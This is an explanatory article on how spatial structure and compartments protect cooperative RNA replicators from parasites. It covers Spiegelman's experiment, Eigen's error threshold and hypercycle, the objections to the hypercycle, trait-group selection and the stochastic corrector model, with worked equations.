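# How spatial structure and compartments protect cooperative replicators from parasites

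## Self-copying molecules and the free riders among them (1967–1971)

A replicator is anything that is copied, by itself or by something else, and passes its differences on to the copies. RNA molecules, viruses and self-copying computer programs are all replicators. Cooperators are replicators that help others to be copied, or help their group, even though this reduces their own copying. A parasite, or free rider, uses this help but gives none. Because it avoids that reduction, it tends to multiply faster than the cooperators it depends on, and if it displaces them, all copying stops.

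The problem of parasitic replicators comes from research on the origin of life. Many biologists think that life passed through an "RNA world", in which RNA both stored genetic information and catalysed reactions, including the copying of other RNA. Such a world would have had parasites almost from the start. Most of the proposed remedies rely on structure, meaning anything that keeps neighbours together for a time, such as a surface, a droplet or a dividing vesicle. The problem is easiest to see in a well-mixed population, which lacks this structure, so that every replicator is equally likely to meet every other.

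RNA is a chain of four kinds of building block, or letters (A, C, G and U). A pairs with U, and G with C, so a copier uses the original strand as a template to build a complementary one. Copying the complement then reproduces the original sequence.

### Exponential competition

If every molecule of a type gives rise to new ones at a constant rate r, their number x grows as dx/dt = rx, and so x(t) = x(0)·exp(rt). For two types with rates r₁ and r₂, the ratio of their numbers is

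x₁(t)/x₂(t) = [x₁(0)/x₂(0)] · exp((r₁ − r₂)t)

Diluting the mixture removes both types in equal proportion, so their ratio doesn't change. A shortage of building blocks slows the divergence but doesn't reverse it, provided that both types draw on the same stock and are affected equally. The two can coexist only if something makes their growth rates exactly equal, as Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues point out in *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* (2017).

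Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969), in *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, grew two RNA variants with one building block in short supply. One doubled every 1.81 minutes and the other every 1.16. Their growth rates, r, differ by about 0.21 per minute, so the ratio of the faster variant to the slower doubles about every 3.2 minutes. If the faster variant started as one molecule in a million and fresh solution kept both growing, it would match the slower one in number after about 64 minutes. With an advantage of only one per cent, the faster variant would still catch up, but the ratio would double only once for every hundred doublings of the slower one.

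Some chemical systems are an exception because the new copy sticks to its template and blocks it. The growth rate is then proportional to the square root of the number present (dx/dt = r√x), which chemists call parabolic growth. Rare types have an advantage, the ratio of two types settles at (r₁/r₂)², and in principle any number of types can coexist. Szilágyi and colleagues see little use in this for evolution, because the blocking that protects slow types also stops selection from replacing them with better ones.

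### Spiegelman's experiment

Qβ is a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. Its genome is a single strand of RNA, and one of its genes encodes the catalytic part of the replicase, the enzyme that copies the genome. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, put purified replicase in a test tube with viral RNA and the four nucleotides that make up RNA. They wanted to know what would happen to RNA molecules if they only had to "multiply, with the biological proviso that they do so as rapidly as possible".

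The first reaction, in a quarter of a millilitre, ran for 20 minutes at 35°C. The experimenters then moved 0.02 millilitres into a fresh tube with new enzyme and new building blocks, and made 74 such transfers in all. Each transfer diluted the RNA about thirteenfold, so any type that multiplied less than that between transfers eventually disappeared. The experimenters also cut the time per tube in stages, to 15, 10, 7 and finally 5 minutes, to maintain the selection pressure as the RNA replicated faster.

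The RNA could no longer infect bacteria after the fourth transfer, and by the ninth, none of the original size remained. Both changes came before the first cut in incubation time, so competition during 20-minute incubations was enough to start the decline. By the end, the surviving molecule had lost 83 per cent of the genome, keeping about 550 of the 3,600 letters that biologists then ascribed to Qβ. *The Three Faces of Riboviral Spontaneous Mutation* gives the genome's length as 4,217 letters, so the true loss was probably a little larger. Counted in letters, new RNA accumulated 2.6 times as fast as with the original virus. Since each molecule was only 17 per cent as long, Mills and colleagues calculated that new molecules appeared 15 times as fast.

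The chemist Manfred Eigen doubted that last figure in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules* (1971). He accepted that individual molecules had become appreciably faster, but argued that several enzymes may travel along one long template at the same time, in which case cutting the template to a sixth of its length doesn't cut the copying time to a sixth. His objection affects the size of r₁ − r₂ but not its sign, which determines which replicator wins.

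According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final RNA had lost all three of the original genes but kept the site that the replicase recognises. Losing the replicase gene did not put the RNA at a disadvantage, because nothing in the tube translated genes into protein and the experimenters supplied replicase with every transfer. Being shorter was also only one way for an RNA to copy faster. The two variants that Levisohn and Spiegelman compared on scarce building blocks did not differ significantly in length.

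The short RNA was not quite a parasite in the test tube, because the experimenters, not other replicators, supplied the replicase it needed. It would be a parasite in a cell infected with Qβ, because it binds the replicase strongly but does not encode it. Mills and colleagues recognized this and suggested using such molecules to interfere with the virus. Parasites can also arise without descending from a useful molecule. *In vitro characterisation of the MS2 RNA polymerase complex reveals host factors* reports that purified Qβ replicase began to produce short, fast-copying RNAs within about ten minutes without an added template. The replicase of another virus, MS2, produced none in 75 minutes, so the effect depends on the enzyme.

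### The error threshold and Eigen's paradox

The viral genes disappeared because they were useless in the tube. Eigen showed that copying errors can destroy a useful sequence too.

Take a functional sequence, the wild type, with concentration x_w and copying rate A_w. A fraction Q of its copies are perfect and the rest are mutants. Lump all the mutants together, with concentration x_m and copying rate A_m, and let an outflow Φ hold the total constant. In the notation of Szilágyi and colleagues:

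dx_w/dt = x_w(Q·A_w − Φ)

dx_m/dt = x_m(A_m − Φ) + (1 − Q)·A_w·x_w

Suppose the wild type has become rare. Almost everything is then mutant, the outflow that balances growth is close to A_m, and the wild type recovers only if Q·A_w is greater than A_m. If each of L letters has a chance μ of being wrong, a copy is perfect with probability Q = (1 − μ)^L, which is close to exp(−μL). Put this into the condition and take logarithms:

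L < ln(A_w/A_m)/μ

For a given length, the error threshold is the highest μ that satisfies this condition. Above it, selection can no longer preserve the sequence, even though the wild type still replicates fastest.

If the error rate is one per cent and the wild type multiplies about 2.7 times as fast as its mutants (so that the logarithm is 1), the limit is 100 letters. A better wild type raises the limit only slowly, because the limit depends on the logarithm of its advantage. A tenfold advantage allows 230 letters and a hundredfold advantage 460, whereas halving the error rate doubles the limit. Eigen judged from how strongly the letters pair that copying without a catalyst would hardly reach 99 per cent accuracy, and he estimated that it could sustain sequences of at most 30 to 100 letters.

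Qβ has a protein enzyme and copies its genome much more accurately. *The Role of Chemistry Across Disciplines From Humanities to Life Sciences* describes experiments in which the biologist Weissmann found about three errors per 10,000 letters, or 1.3 per copy of the whole genome. At that rate, only about 28 per cent of copies would be perfect. By the formula, the wild type must then reproduce about 3.5 times as fast as its average mutant, which leaves the virus little margin for more errors.

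The formula simplifies by treating all mutants as equally poor and ignoring mutations that restore the wild type. L should count only the letters the function depends on. Growth that isn't exponential also changes the result. In a model by Paczkó et al. (2024), parabolic growth softens the threshold.

Still, Papastavrou, Horning and Joyce (2024) produced the effect in *RNA-catalyzed evolution of catalytic RNA*, using two ribozymes (RNA molecules that act as catalysts) that copy other RNA. They used each to copy the hammerhead, a ribozyme of about 34 letters that cuts RNA, and in every round they kept only the hammerheads that still cut. Over a full cycle of making a complement and copying it back, one copier got 81.4 per cent of the letters right and the other 89.1 per cent. After eight rounds, the hammerheads from the less accurate copier had drifted to nearly random sequences and barely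 cut, despite the selection. Those from the more accurate copier kept their function and produced fitter variants. Protein enzymes amplified the survivors between rounds, but a control run showed no significant selection from that step.

An accurate copier is a complicated molecule, and so presumably a long one, but a long molecule lasts only where copying is already accurate. This circular dependence is called Eigen's paradox.

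Chemists have since narrowed the gap with shorter ribozymes. Earlier RNA-copying ribozymes were roughly 150 to 300 letters long. Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, searched pools of random sequences and arrived at a 45-letter ribozyme, QT45. It makes its own complement with 94.1 per cent accuracy per letter, and 10.9 per cent of the full-length products are perfect. With Q at 0.109, QT45 would have to multiply more than nine times as fast as its average mutant to persist, and any errors in copying the complement back into the original would raise that requirement. QT45 doesn't yet sustain itself. Yields were about 0.2 per cent in 72 days, and the two copying steps ran in separate reactions, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Bridging the gap from chemistry to life*.

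Another way to avoid the paradox is to divide the information among several short molecules, each below the threshold. But molecules that draw on the same building blocks compete, and by the exponential rule all but the fastest disappear. To coexist, they would have to help one another. The best-known proposal of this kind is the hypercycle, a ring of replicators in which each helps the next to be copied.

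### Copying as a public good

In a well-mixed solution, copying is a public good, meaning a benefit open to every molecule, whether or not it contributed. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* describes a laboratory example in which "host" RNA encodes Qβ replicase, and a separate apparatus translates the gene into the enzyme. Parasitic RNA appears spontaneously and lacks an intact copy of the gene, but the enzyme still copies it.

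While a ribozyme is copying other molecules, it can't be copied itself. Gianni and colleagues note that QT45 must fold to work as a copier and unfold to serve as a template, so one molecule can't do both at once. A mutant that never folds copies nothing but is always available as a template.

Suppose copiers, at concentration c, spend a fraction f of their time folded, and parasites never fold. Copying happens when a folded copier meets an unfolded molecule, with rate constant k. Each parasite then multiplies at rate kfc, and each copier at kfc(1 − f). The difference, kf²c, is positive for any mix of the two types, so the parasites' share can only rise. The rise slows as copiers grow scarce, because all copying slows with them. By then most molecules can't copy anything, and the population dies out because molecules decay faster than they are replaced.

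If a mutant copier works twice as fast while spending the same time folded, it makes extra copies of whatever templates it meets, including parasites, in proportion to their numbers. So the mutant gains no advantage over its competitors, and it loses out if working faster requires more folding or a longer chain. A mutant that is a better template keeps the whole benefit. Selection in a well-mixed population therefore favours better templates over better copiers, even though the population can't last without copiers.

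The argument depends at every step on the molecules being well mixed. If a copier's neighbours are mostly its own relatives, it mostly copies other copiers, and copiers can then outcompete the free riders.

### Two kinds of stability and three possible outcomes

Whether such grouping is enough depends on what the cooperators have to withstand. Ecological stability is the survival of a fixed set of replicator types without new mutations. Szilágyi and colleagues define it as robustness against outside disturbances, such as a change in temperature or acidity. Evolutionary stability is survival when mutation keeps producing new and stronger parasites. If cooperators survive in a model with one added parasite of fixed strength, that result establishes only ecological stability. This is little evidence that early replicators would survive, because at error rates of a few per cent per letter, new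 mutants appear in every generation.

Structure can then lead to one of three outcomes: delay, in which the parasites still take over, but later than in a well-mixed population; coexistence, in which they persist without taking over; or exclusion, in which they die out.

Delay can look like coexistence if observation ends too early. The faster RNA variant that began as one molecule in a million would still be rarer than one in a thousand after half an hour, and anyone who stopped watching then would have reported a stable population. It is safer to check whether the parasites' share rises or falls from different starting points. If it tends to rise from every starting point, however slowly, the structure only delays them. Coexistence requires that parasites gain when they are rare and lose when they are common, perhaps with large swings in between. Exclusion requires that they lose even when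 they are rare. The outcome can also differ between the two kinds of stability, since a population may exclude every parasite present at the start but only delay the ones that evolve later.

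## The hypercycle and why parasites destroy it (1971–1981)

Eigen proposed the hypercycle in 1971, in the same paper as the error threshold. He and the theoretical chemist Peter Schuster developed the theory in *A principle of natural self-organization* (1977) and *The Hypercycle* (1978). The hypercycle links short molecules in a ring to keep them from displacing one another, so that five molecules of 100 letters each can together hold as much information as one of 500.

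In a ring of three, R₁ speeds up the copying of R₂, R₂ speeds up the copying of R₃, and R₃ speeds up the copying of R₁. In Eigen's original version, each RNA encoded an enzyme that copied the next RNA, so the ring needed machinery for translating RNA into protein. Biologists did not yet know about ribozymes, which would allow the RNA molecules to help one another directly.

Eigen and Schuster (1982), in *Stages of Emerging Life*, gave the virus Qβ as a simple natural example of a hypercycle. Its RNA encodes part of its own replicase, which makes it a ring with a single member. When Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz reviewed the field in *Hypercycle* (2016), nobody had yet demonstrated a hypercycle experimentally.

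### How the ring keeps its members together

In a ring of n members, the concentration x_i of member i changes as

dx_i/dt = x_i·[Q(A_i + K_i·x_{i−1}) − Φ]

A_i is the member's copying rate without help. K_i·x_{i−1} is the extra copying due to the previous member, and it depends on that member's concentration because a helper has to meet a template to help copy it. K_i measures how effective the help is. As in the error-threshold equations, Q is the fraction of copies that are correct and Φ is the outflow that holds the total constant. To close the ring, x_0 stands for x_n.

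Each member of a hypercycle helps to copy a molecule that already exists. The reaction is R₁ + R₂ → R₁ + 2R₂, which leaves R₁ unchanged and adds one R₂. In an ordinary cycle of reactions, by contrast, A turns into B, B into C, and C back into A. Szilágyi and colleagues complain that the literature keeps calling such cycles hypercycles. *On the propagation of a conceptual error concerning hypercycles and cooperation* (2013) describes a similar confusion with networks whose members catalyse one another's formation but not one another's replication. Nilesh Vaidya and colleagues built a network of this kind in 2012, from ribozyme fragments that helped one another to join up, and Szostak and colleagues accordingly do not count it as a hypercycle. If a member disappears, a network that makes its members from fragments may be able to make it again. But in a hypercycle x_i multiplies the whole right-hand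 side of the equation, so a member that reaches zero stays there.

A ring of two shows how help prevents competitive exclusion. Leave out unaided copying, give both members the same K, and write k for QK, the rate at which help produces correct copies. Then

d/dt ln(x₁/x₂) = k(x₂ − x₁)

In a ring of two, the rarer member grows faster because its helper is more common, so the two growth rates become equal. A longer ring is in balance when k_i·x_{i−1} is the same for every member, so a weak helper ends up more common than a strong one. The ring has to be closed because a first member without a helper would fall behind, and then so would the members after it.

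All this happens only if the molecules are concentrated enough. Suppose also that, without help, R₁ copies itself faster than R₂, and ignore errors. The two growth rates are then equal when x₁ − x₂ = (A₁ − A₂)/K. The difference between two concentrations can't exceed their total, so the pair can coexist only if the total is greater than (A₁ − A₂)/K. In a more dilute solution, R₁ displaces R₂ as if there were no ring. More generally, Eigen and Schuster note that as the total concentration approaches zero, unaided copying dominates and ordinary selection returns.

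### Ring size

If all members are equally good at helping, each has a share of 1/n in the balanced state. Suppose one of them becomes slightly too common. The next member then gets too much help and overshoots, then the one after that, and the surplus travels round the ring as a wave. Working out the equations for small disturbances shows that the most persistent wave grows or shrinks at the rate

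(k/n)·cos(360°/n)

For two or three members this rate is negative, and the ring settles to a steady state. For five it is positive, about 0.06k, and the disturbance grows into a permanent oscillation. For four it is exactly zero, so the outcome depends on smaller effects that the approximation leaves out, and these slowly damp the oscillation. Eigen's 1971 calculations put the start of permanent oscillation at four members, but later analysis moved it to five.

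In the equations, a ring of any size can oscillate forever. But in large rings each member periodically becomes very rare, and real molecules come in whole numbers. If a pool contains 10,000 molecules and one member's predicted share is one in 100,000, that member has probably disappeared, and the rest of the ring will follow. *Error Propagation in the Hypercycle* therefore concludes that the gain in information "may not be very impressive after all". Szilágyi and colleagues think that half a dozen sequences might coexist. That is only slightly more than Eigen and Schuster's estimate of the minimum for even a primitive translation system, which was at least four RNAs, one for each of four amino acids.

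### How many members copying errors allow

Mutants restrict the ring further, even if they take no help from it. Silvestre and Fontanari (2008), in *The information capacity of hypercycles*, calculated by how much. They gave every molecule, mutants included, the same unaided copying rate, and measured time so that this rate equals 1. If each of the n members has a share x, one molecule of a member produces correct copies at the rate Q(1 + Kx). Averaged over all molecules, mutants included, total production is 1 + nKx². The ring holds steady when the two are equal:

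nKx² − KQx + (1 − Q) = 0

This equation has real solutions only if

n ≤ KQ²/[4(1 − Q)]

With K = 100 and an error rate of one per cent per letter, Q is about 0.37 for members of 100 letters, and the ring can have five of them, or 500 letters in all. Members of 50 letters allow a ring of 23 and a total of 1,150 letters. Members of ten letters allow 215 and a total of 2,150, but a ten-letter RNA is much shorter than even the 45-letter copier QT45. Shortening the members further brings the total closer to K/(4μ), where μ is the error rate per letter, but can't take it past that limit, which here is 2,500 letters. Raising the limit would take more effective help or more accurate copying.

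These figures are generous because Silvestre and Fontanari counted a ring as viable even if it oscillated, however close to zero its members' numbers fell. They had no proof that the formula holds for oscillating rings, but it matched their simulations, in which a ring of 12 with K = 1,000 collapsed when Q fell below about 0.196. If mutants also receive help, the limit is lower still. However, Szilágyi and colleagues note that for some levels of copying accuracy, a ring can preserve information that a single long molecule would lose.

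The quadratic also has a smaller solution, which is the minimum starting concentration. Four members of 50 letters, again with K = 100 and one per cent errors, each settle at about 14 per cent of the mixture. If they start in equal amounts below about 0.7 per cent each, they help each other too little to make up for their copying errors, and the mutants take over.

### Why an established ring resists replacement

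A ring that has settled into balance grows as a unit. Without an outflow, its total concentration C follows dC/dt = qC², where q is a constant that measures the ring's efficiency. The solution is

C(t) = C(0)/(1 − q·C(0)·t)

This is hyperbolic growth, which is faster than exponential. If the supply of building blocks never ran out, C would become infinite at time 1/(q·C(0)).

Each molecule in the ring multiplies at the rate qC, so a common ring grows faster than a rare one. If a new ring shares no members with the established ring and starts at one thousandth of its concentration, it needs a q more than a thousand times as large to outgrow it. With exponential growth, any advantage would be enough. Eigen and Schuster called the result "once for ever" decisions. They conjectured that rings with no member in common can't coexist, and the mathematician Josef Hofbauer later proved it.

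Eigen considered this a merit of the theory because it could explain why all life uses one genetic code and molecules of one handedness. But it is also a serious handicap, because the first successful hypercycle shuts out better ones, whereas single replicators improve when better ones replace them.

### The parasite's condition

Eigen thought the same effect protected the ring from parasites. He wrote that a parasite with a higher selective value than the ring's members could prevent a ring from forming if the parasite was there first, but that parasites that appeared later would have "no chance of growing". Szostak and colleagues repeat this argument but also report the case against it.

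The argument works for a rival ring, which has to get its help from its own scarce members. A parasite gets its help from a member of the established ring, and that member is already common. Let member j help both the next true member, m, and a parasite, p. Leaving out unaided copying,

dx_m/dt = x_m(k·x_j − Φ)

dx_p/dt = x_p(k_p·x_j − Φ)

Divide each equation by its own concentration and subtract. The outflow cancels:

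d/dt ln(x_p/x_m) = (k_p − k)·x_j

If k_p is greater than k, the parasite gains on the true member from the moment it appears. Its rarity does not slow this gain, because its own concentration does not appear on the right-hand side of the equation. If k_p is smaller, the parasite dies out. If k_p equals k, the ratio of parasite to true member changes only by chance.

In a balanced ring of four members, x_j = 0.25. If k = 1 and k_p = 1.2, the ratio of parasite to true member grows at 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 per unit of time and doubles about every 14 units. A parasite that starts at one for every thousand true members becomes as common as the true member after ln(1000)/0.05, or about 138 units. The actual time is slightly longer because the growing parasite dilutes the whole ring, which lowers x_j a little.

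The damage then spreads round the ring. Suppose the helper is member 1 and the true member is member 2. As 2 becomes rare, 3 gets less help and declines, then 4, and finally 1, which also helps the parasite. As member 1 disappears, the parasite and member 2 both grow more slowly, but the ratio of parasite to member 2 keeps rising. In the end almost everything left is parasite, nothing copies it any more, and it decays. With an advantage of 2 per cent instead of 20, the same thing would happen but take about ten times as long.

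Parasites with k_p greater than k arise easily, because a parasite only has to be a good template, while a true member must also be a good helper. A shorter parasite has a further advantage because it is copied correctly more often, and k stands for QK, the rate of correct copies. At one per cent errors per letter, Q is 0.37 for a member of 100 letters and 0.61 for a parasite of 50, so with equal K, k_p is about 1.6 times k. The parasite's full advantage is larger still, since many of its faulty copies are still parasites, while a faulty copy of a true member usually is not a true member. A well-mixed hypercycle is therefore ecologically stable against weak parasites but not evolutionarily stable, because mutation will sooner or later produce a strong one. Hogeweg and Takeuchi (2003) call this sensitivity a major problem for hypercycles as a way past the error threshold.

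The ring can't gain new members without taking the same risk. Eigen and Schuster expected rings to grow when a mutant inserted itself between two members, taking help from j and passing help on to m. Let N be the newcomer and h the strength of its help to m. Then

d/dt ln(x_N/x_m) = (k_N − k)·x_j − h·x_N

The newcomer can spread from rarity only if k_N is greater than k, the same condition a parasite must meet. If it gives help, the last term slows its spread as it becomes common, and the two can coexist, but if h is zero, nothing slows it down. The last term is negligible while the newcomer is rare, so selection favours a useful new member and a parasite equally at that stage.

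### Shortcut mutants

A mutant can also harm the ring while still helping another member. In a ring of five, each member helps the next, and 5 helps 1. If a mutant of member 2, written 2′, helps 4 instead of 3, it creates a shorter ring of 1, 2′, 4 and 5.

Member 1 helps both 2 and 2′. If 2′ is a slightly better template, it displaces 2 by the parasite's condition, 3 loses its only helper, and the ring shrinks to four members. If the two are equally good templates, their ratio changes only by chance, but the ring can still shrink if 2′ happens to become as common as 2. If all help is equally strong, member 3 grows at k·x₂ − Φ and member 4 at k(x₃ + x₂′) − Φ, so 4 grows faster than 3 by k(x₃ + x₂′ − x₂). Once 2′ is as common as 2, this difference is positive for as long as any of member 3 is left, and 3 dwindles away. The original member 2 then helps no other member and has become a parasite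 itself.

The shorter ring also grows faster. In a balanced ring each member gets help from 1/n of the molecules, so going from five members to four raises the growth rate from k/5 to k/4, an increase of 25 per cent. The established ring's larger numbers don't prevent this, because the new ring starts with members 1, 4 and 5 already common. The oscillations also die down in a ring of four, whereas they persist in a ring of five. But if each member holds 100 letters, the shortcut reduces the ring from 500 letters to 400, and another shortcut can remove 100 more.

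In 1971 Eigen had described such shrinking as a possible advantage that could bring the ring to its best size. But the smallest ring grows best, and Eigen and Schuster needed the ring to hold more information. Szilágyi and colleagues consider shortcuts a problem even where structure keeps ordinary parasites in check, and they call the hypercycle "evolutionarily unstable".

### The dispute of 1979–1981

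The biologist John Maynard Smith raised the objection in 1979. As Szostak and colleagues summarise it, a member that helps another molecule replicate is behaving altruistically, and selection can't maintain this behaviour in the ring. If a mutant of member i gives better help to i + 1, the extra help speeds up the ring and eventually comes back to member i, but it benefits the mutant and the original equally. Similarly, a molecule that copies others faster gains no advantage over its competitors in any other well-mixed solution.

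Carsten Bresch, Ursula Niesert and D. Harnasch published a related criticism in 1980. Niesert, Harnasch and Bresch restated it for Eigen's version with enzymes in *Origin of Life Between Scylla and Charybdis* (1981). Each RNA must be a good target for the enzyme that copies it and must encode the enzyme that copies the next RNA, and at least some of the RNAs must also take part in translation. Selection directly favors only RNAs that are good targets.

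Eigen anticipated much of this in 1971, when he wrote that the whole system would share the benefit of a helpful mutation unless the mutant was inside a compartment, and that the ring would soon have to "escape into a compartment". Eigen and Schuster repeated the point in 1982, so the two sides agreed that a well-mixed ring could not improve its own helpers. They disagreed about whether the ring was needed once there were compartments.

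Bresch and colleagues proposed the package model as an alternative to the hypercycle. In this model, a small compartment encloses several genes, and a single replicase copies all of them because they share one recognition site. The genes stay together without forming a ring because a package that lacks one of them can't reproduce. Eigen, William Gardiner and Schuster replied in the same year that compartments could assist hypercycles but not replace them. Eigen and Schuster later argued that when a package divides, some daughters miss a gene, and others inherit a complete set with errors in it. Packages must multiply fast enough to make up for both losses, so the error threshold becomes much stricter than in open solution. Eigen and Schuster expected compartments to have appeared "as soon as necessary, but as late as possible".

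The simulations by Niesert and colleagues partly confirmed this. They started each run with 25 identical packages and called a set of conditions hospitable if some packages survived 1,000 generations in all three trials. One package in 20 died by accident in each generation. One copy in 200 was a lethal mutant that destroyed its package's descendants, and these mutants included parasites that attracted the replicase more strongly than normal genes did. Ordinary parasites had lost their function but were copied at the usual rate. Packages with two genes could tolerate up to 35 per cent of copies being ordinary parasites, but the limit fell to 20 per cent with three genes and 9 per cent with five. For genes of 100 letters, the three-gene limit corresponds to an error rate of about 0.22 per cent per letter. Niesert and colleagues assumed that an early replicase would make errors in at least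 0.2 per cent of letters and concluded that life could not have started with more than three genes. A package also had to copy between 20 and 80 molecules between divisions. With fewer, too many daughters would miss a gene, and with more, harmful mutants would accumulate.

A limit of three genes is a weakness of packages, but it doesn't show that the genes in a package would do better as a ring. Enclosing a hypercycle leaves (k_p − k)·x_j unchanged, so a strong parasite still wins in any compartment where it appears. The other compartments survive because the infected one dies without spreading its parasite, which would also happen if the genes did not form a ring. Szostak and colleagues cite later work in which enclosed hypercycles were more sensitive to harmful mutations than simple packages of competing genes.

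## Cooperators in dividing compartments: the stochastic corrector model (from 1975)

When an infected compartment dies without spreading its parasites, compartments without parasites can multiply in its place. Selection then acts both among the replicators within each compartment and among the compartments. Biologists call this multilevel selection. The theory began with animals that form groups for only part of their life cycle.

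### Trait groups

Wilson (1976), in *A Theory of Group Selection*, a thesis built around a paper he published in 1975, pointed out that most plants and animals feed, compete and face predators in small local groups, then disperse, mix and settle into new groups. He called the local groups trait groups. For example, a caterpillar spends its life on one plant or a few, but as a butterfly it crosses whole fields.

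Suppose two trait groups have 200 animals each. Cooperators give a warning cry when a predator approaches, which protects the group but puts the caller at risk. Group A has 150 cooperators and 50 free riders, while group B has 50 cooperators and 150 free riders. In group A, where warnings are frequent, 60 per cent of the cooperators and 70 per cent of the free riders survive. In group B, only 30 per cent of the cooperators and 40 per cent of the free riders survive. The cooperators' share falls in both groups, from 75 to 72 per cent in A and from 25 to 20 per cent in B. But 105 cooperators and only 95 free riders survive in total, so the cooperators' share of the whole population rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent. The survivors then mix and form new groups, which start with a larger share of cooperators overall. If the groups never mixed, free riders would eventually take over each of them.

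The gain depends on how much the groups differ. Let a cooperator change its own fitness, meaning its expected number of offspring, by s, and the fitness of every other member of its group by h. If each group has N members, Wilson's condition for cooperators to spread is

s > h, if all groups have the same composition

s > 0, if animals settle into groups at random

s > −(N − 1)h, if each group consists of a single type

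Random grouping is therefore enough for a trait to spread if it benefits its bearer slightly and its neighbours much more, but not if it reduces its bearer's own number of offspring.

The same holds for replicators. Mariano and Fontanari (2024), in *Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Approach to the Population Dynamics of Early Replicators*, modelled cooperators that make an enzyme which speeds up copying for everything in their group. Groups of n replicators form at random and then dissolve. Each cooperator pays a cost C and adds a total benefit B, which all n members share equally. The cooperators' share of the population, x, then changes at a rate proportional to

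(B/n − C)·x(1 − x)

Cooperators spread if their own share of the benefit, B/n, is greater than the cost, C. This is Wilson's condition s > 0 in another form. If an enzyme's benefit is ten times its cost, cooperators that make it spread in groups of fewer than ten and disappear in larger ones. The sign of B/n − C does not depend on how common cooperators are, so one type always replaces the other.

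Traits that require a greater sacrifice can spread if cooperators tend to end up together. In Wilson's example, several female insects lay their eggs at one site. If each lays ten, every larva has nine siblings with the same trait. The trait can then spread even if a cooperative larva gives up almost nine times as much as each neighbour gains. Biologists call this kin selection when the cooperators are together because they are relatives. Wilson conceded that kin selection could also explain every trait his model could, but he thought his model enlarged the range of situations in which such traits evolve.

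Maynard Smith objected that a trait group is not a true unit of selection. As Szilágyi and colleagues explain it, the whole population mixes in every generation, so a group with a good composition leaves scattered individuals rather than new groups like itself. Selection can act on groups as such only if they persist and pass on their composition. Free riders that can't multiply without cooperators are a partial exception. Some defective viruses, for example, reproduce only alongside complete ones. A group made up only of defective viruses leaves no offspring, so even in temporary groups the complete viruses either win or coexist with them.

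### How the stochastic corrector works

The packages of Bresch and colleagues persist because they divide without mixing with one another. But selection among them is crude, because any package with at least one copy of each gene divides at the same rate, regardless of the genes' proportions (Hubai and Kun, *Maximal gene number maintainable by stochastic correction*).

In 1987 Eörs Szathmáry and László Demeter made the rate depend on the proportions. Their stochastic corrector model describes vesicles, which are small droplets of fluid inside a membrane, that contain two types of replicator. Both types contribute to a common good, such as a metabolism that makes building blocks, and a vesicle needs both in order to reproduce. Szilágyi and colleagues give the growth of the two types within a vesicle as

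dx₁/dt = a·x₁(x₁x₂)^¼ − d·x₁ − x₁(x₁ + x₂)/K

dx₂/dt = b·x₂(x₁x₂)^¼ − d·x₂ − x₂(x₁ + x₂)/K

Here x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of the two types, a and b are their copying rates, d is the rate at which both decay, and K sets how severely crowding limits growth. The factor (x₁x₂)^¼ stands for the common good, which is the same for both types and zero if either is missing.

Type 1 copies faster, so a is greater than b. Dividing each equation by its own amount and subtracting gives

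d/dt ln(x₁/x₂) = (a − b)(x₁x₂)^¼

The right-hand side is positive whenever both types are present, so type 1 always gains on type 2. As type 2 becomes rare, the common good shrinks, and eventually both types decay. The vesicle needs type 1 too, so type 1 is not a pure parasite, but any surplus of it harms the vesicle. Type 2 is the cooperator in the sense that it contributes to the common good while copying itself more slowly.

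Division interrupts this decline. When a vesicle reaches a set size, it splits in two, and each molecule goes to one daughter or the other at random. Some daughters get a better mixture than their parent had just before it divided. Vesicles with the best mixture grow and divide fastest, and their descendants replace vesicles with worse mixtures.

Suppose that the best mixture is half and half, and that a vesicle starts with 4 cooperators among 8 molecules. By the time it has grown to 16 molecules, 6 are cooperators, and their share has dropped from 50 to 37.5 per cent. If the vesicle now splits into two daughters of 8, a daughter gets 3 cooperators on average. But the chance that it gets at least 4 is

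(3,150 + 720 + 45)/12,870 = 0.30

The denominator is the number of ways to choose 8 molecules out of 16, and the three terms in the numerator count the choices with 4, 5 and 6 cooperators. About 30 per cent of daughters therefore have at least the proportion of cooperators their parent started with.

The two daughters of one vesicle have 6 cooperators between them, so if one gets 4, the other gets only 2. Random division makes the vesicles differ but adds no cooperators, so selection among vesicles has to raise the average. In this example, selection must be strong. If each additional cooperator tripled a daughter's contribution to the next generation, the average would return to about 4 out of 8, but if it only doubled the contribution, the average would be about 3.7.

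Szilágyi and colleagues report a proof that the best mixture is always present once the population of vesicles has settled. Worse mixtures persist alongside it because random copying and division keep producing them. The faster type therefore persists in every generation but cannot take over. The proof covers a fixed set of types, so it establishes only ecological stability.

It also depends on several assumptions. The replicators must copy independently of one another rather than in a ring, and division must not favour either type. Vesicles must be small and must divide before the fast type has taken over inside them. Replicators must also rarely move between vesicles, because a parasite that moves can survive the death of the vesicle it has ruined.

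Blokhuis, Nghe and colleagues (2019), in *Transient Compartmentalization dynamics in the presence of mutations and noise*, object that the model assumes cell division, a sophisticated process that would rule out many settings for the origin of life. They prefer temporary compartments, whose contents mix between rounds. Koonin (2026), in *The first major transition*, considers division less of an obstacle because vesicles made of fatty molecules become physically unstable above a critical size and split without special machinery, much as bacteria without cell walls do.

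### Why group size has to be intermediate

In the example, ten times as many molecules would make the correction almost useless. The vesicle would start with 40 cooperators among 80 molecules and grow to 60 among 160. Its daughters would still average 37.5 per cent cooperators, but chance deviations shrink relative to the total as numbers rise, so only about 0.1 per cent of daughters would get 40 cooperators or more. With a hundred times as many molecules, practically none would match the parent's starting proportion.

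The advantage of small groups is even clearer with pure parasites, because a group that starts without parasites stays free of them until one arises or enters. If a tenth of all replicators are parasites, a new group of 8 has a 43 per cent chance of containing none, compared with about 0.02 per cent for a group of 80. *Multilevel selection favors fragmentation modes that maintain cooperative interactions in multispecies communities* attributes the survival of cooperation in its simulations partly to this effect. If groups were infinitely large, every group would contain some cheaters.

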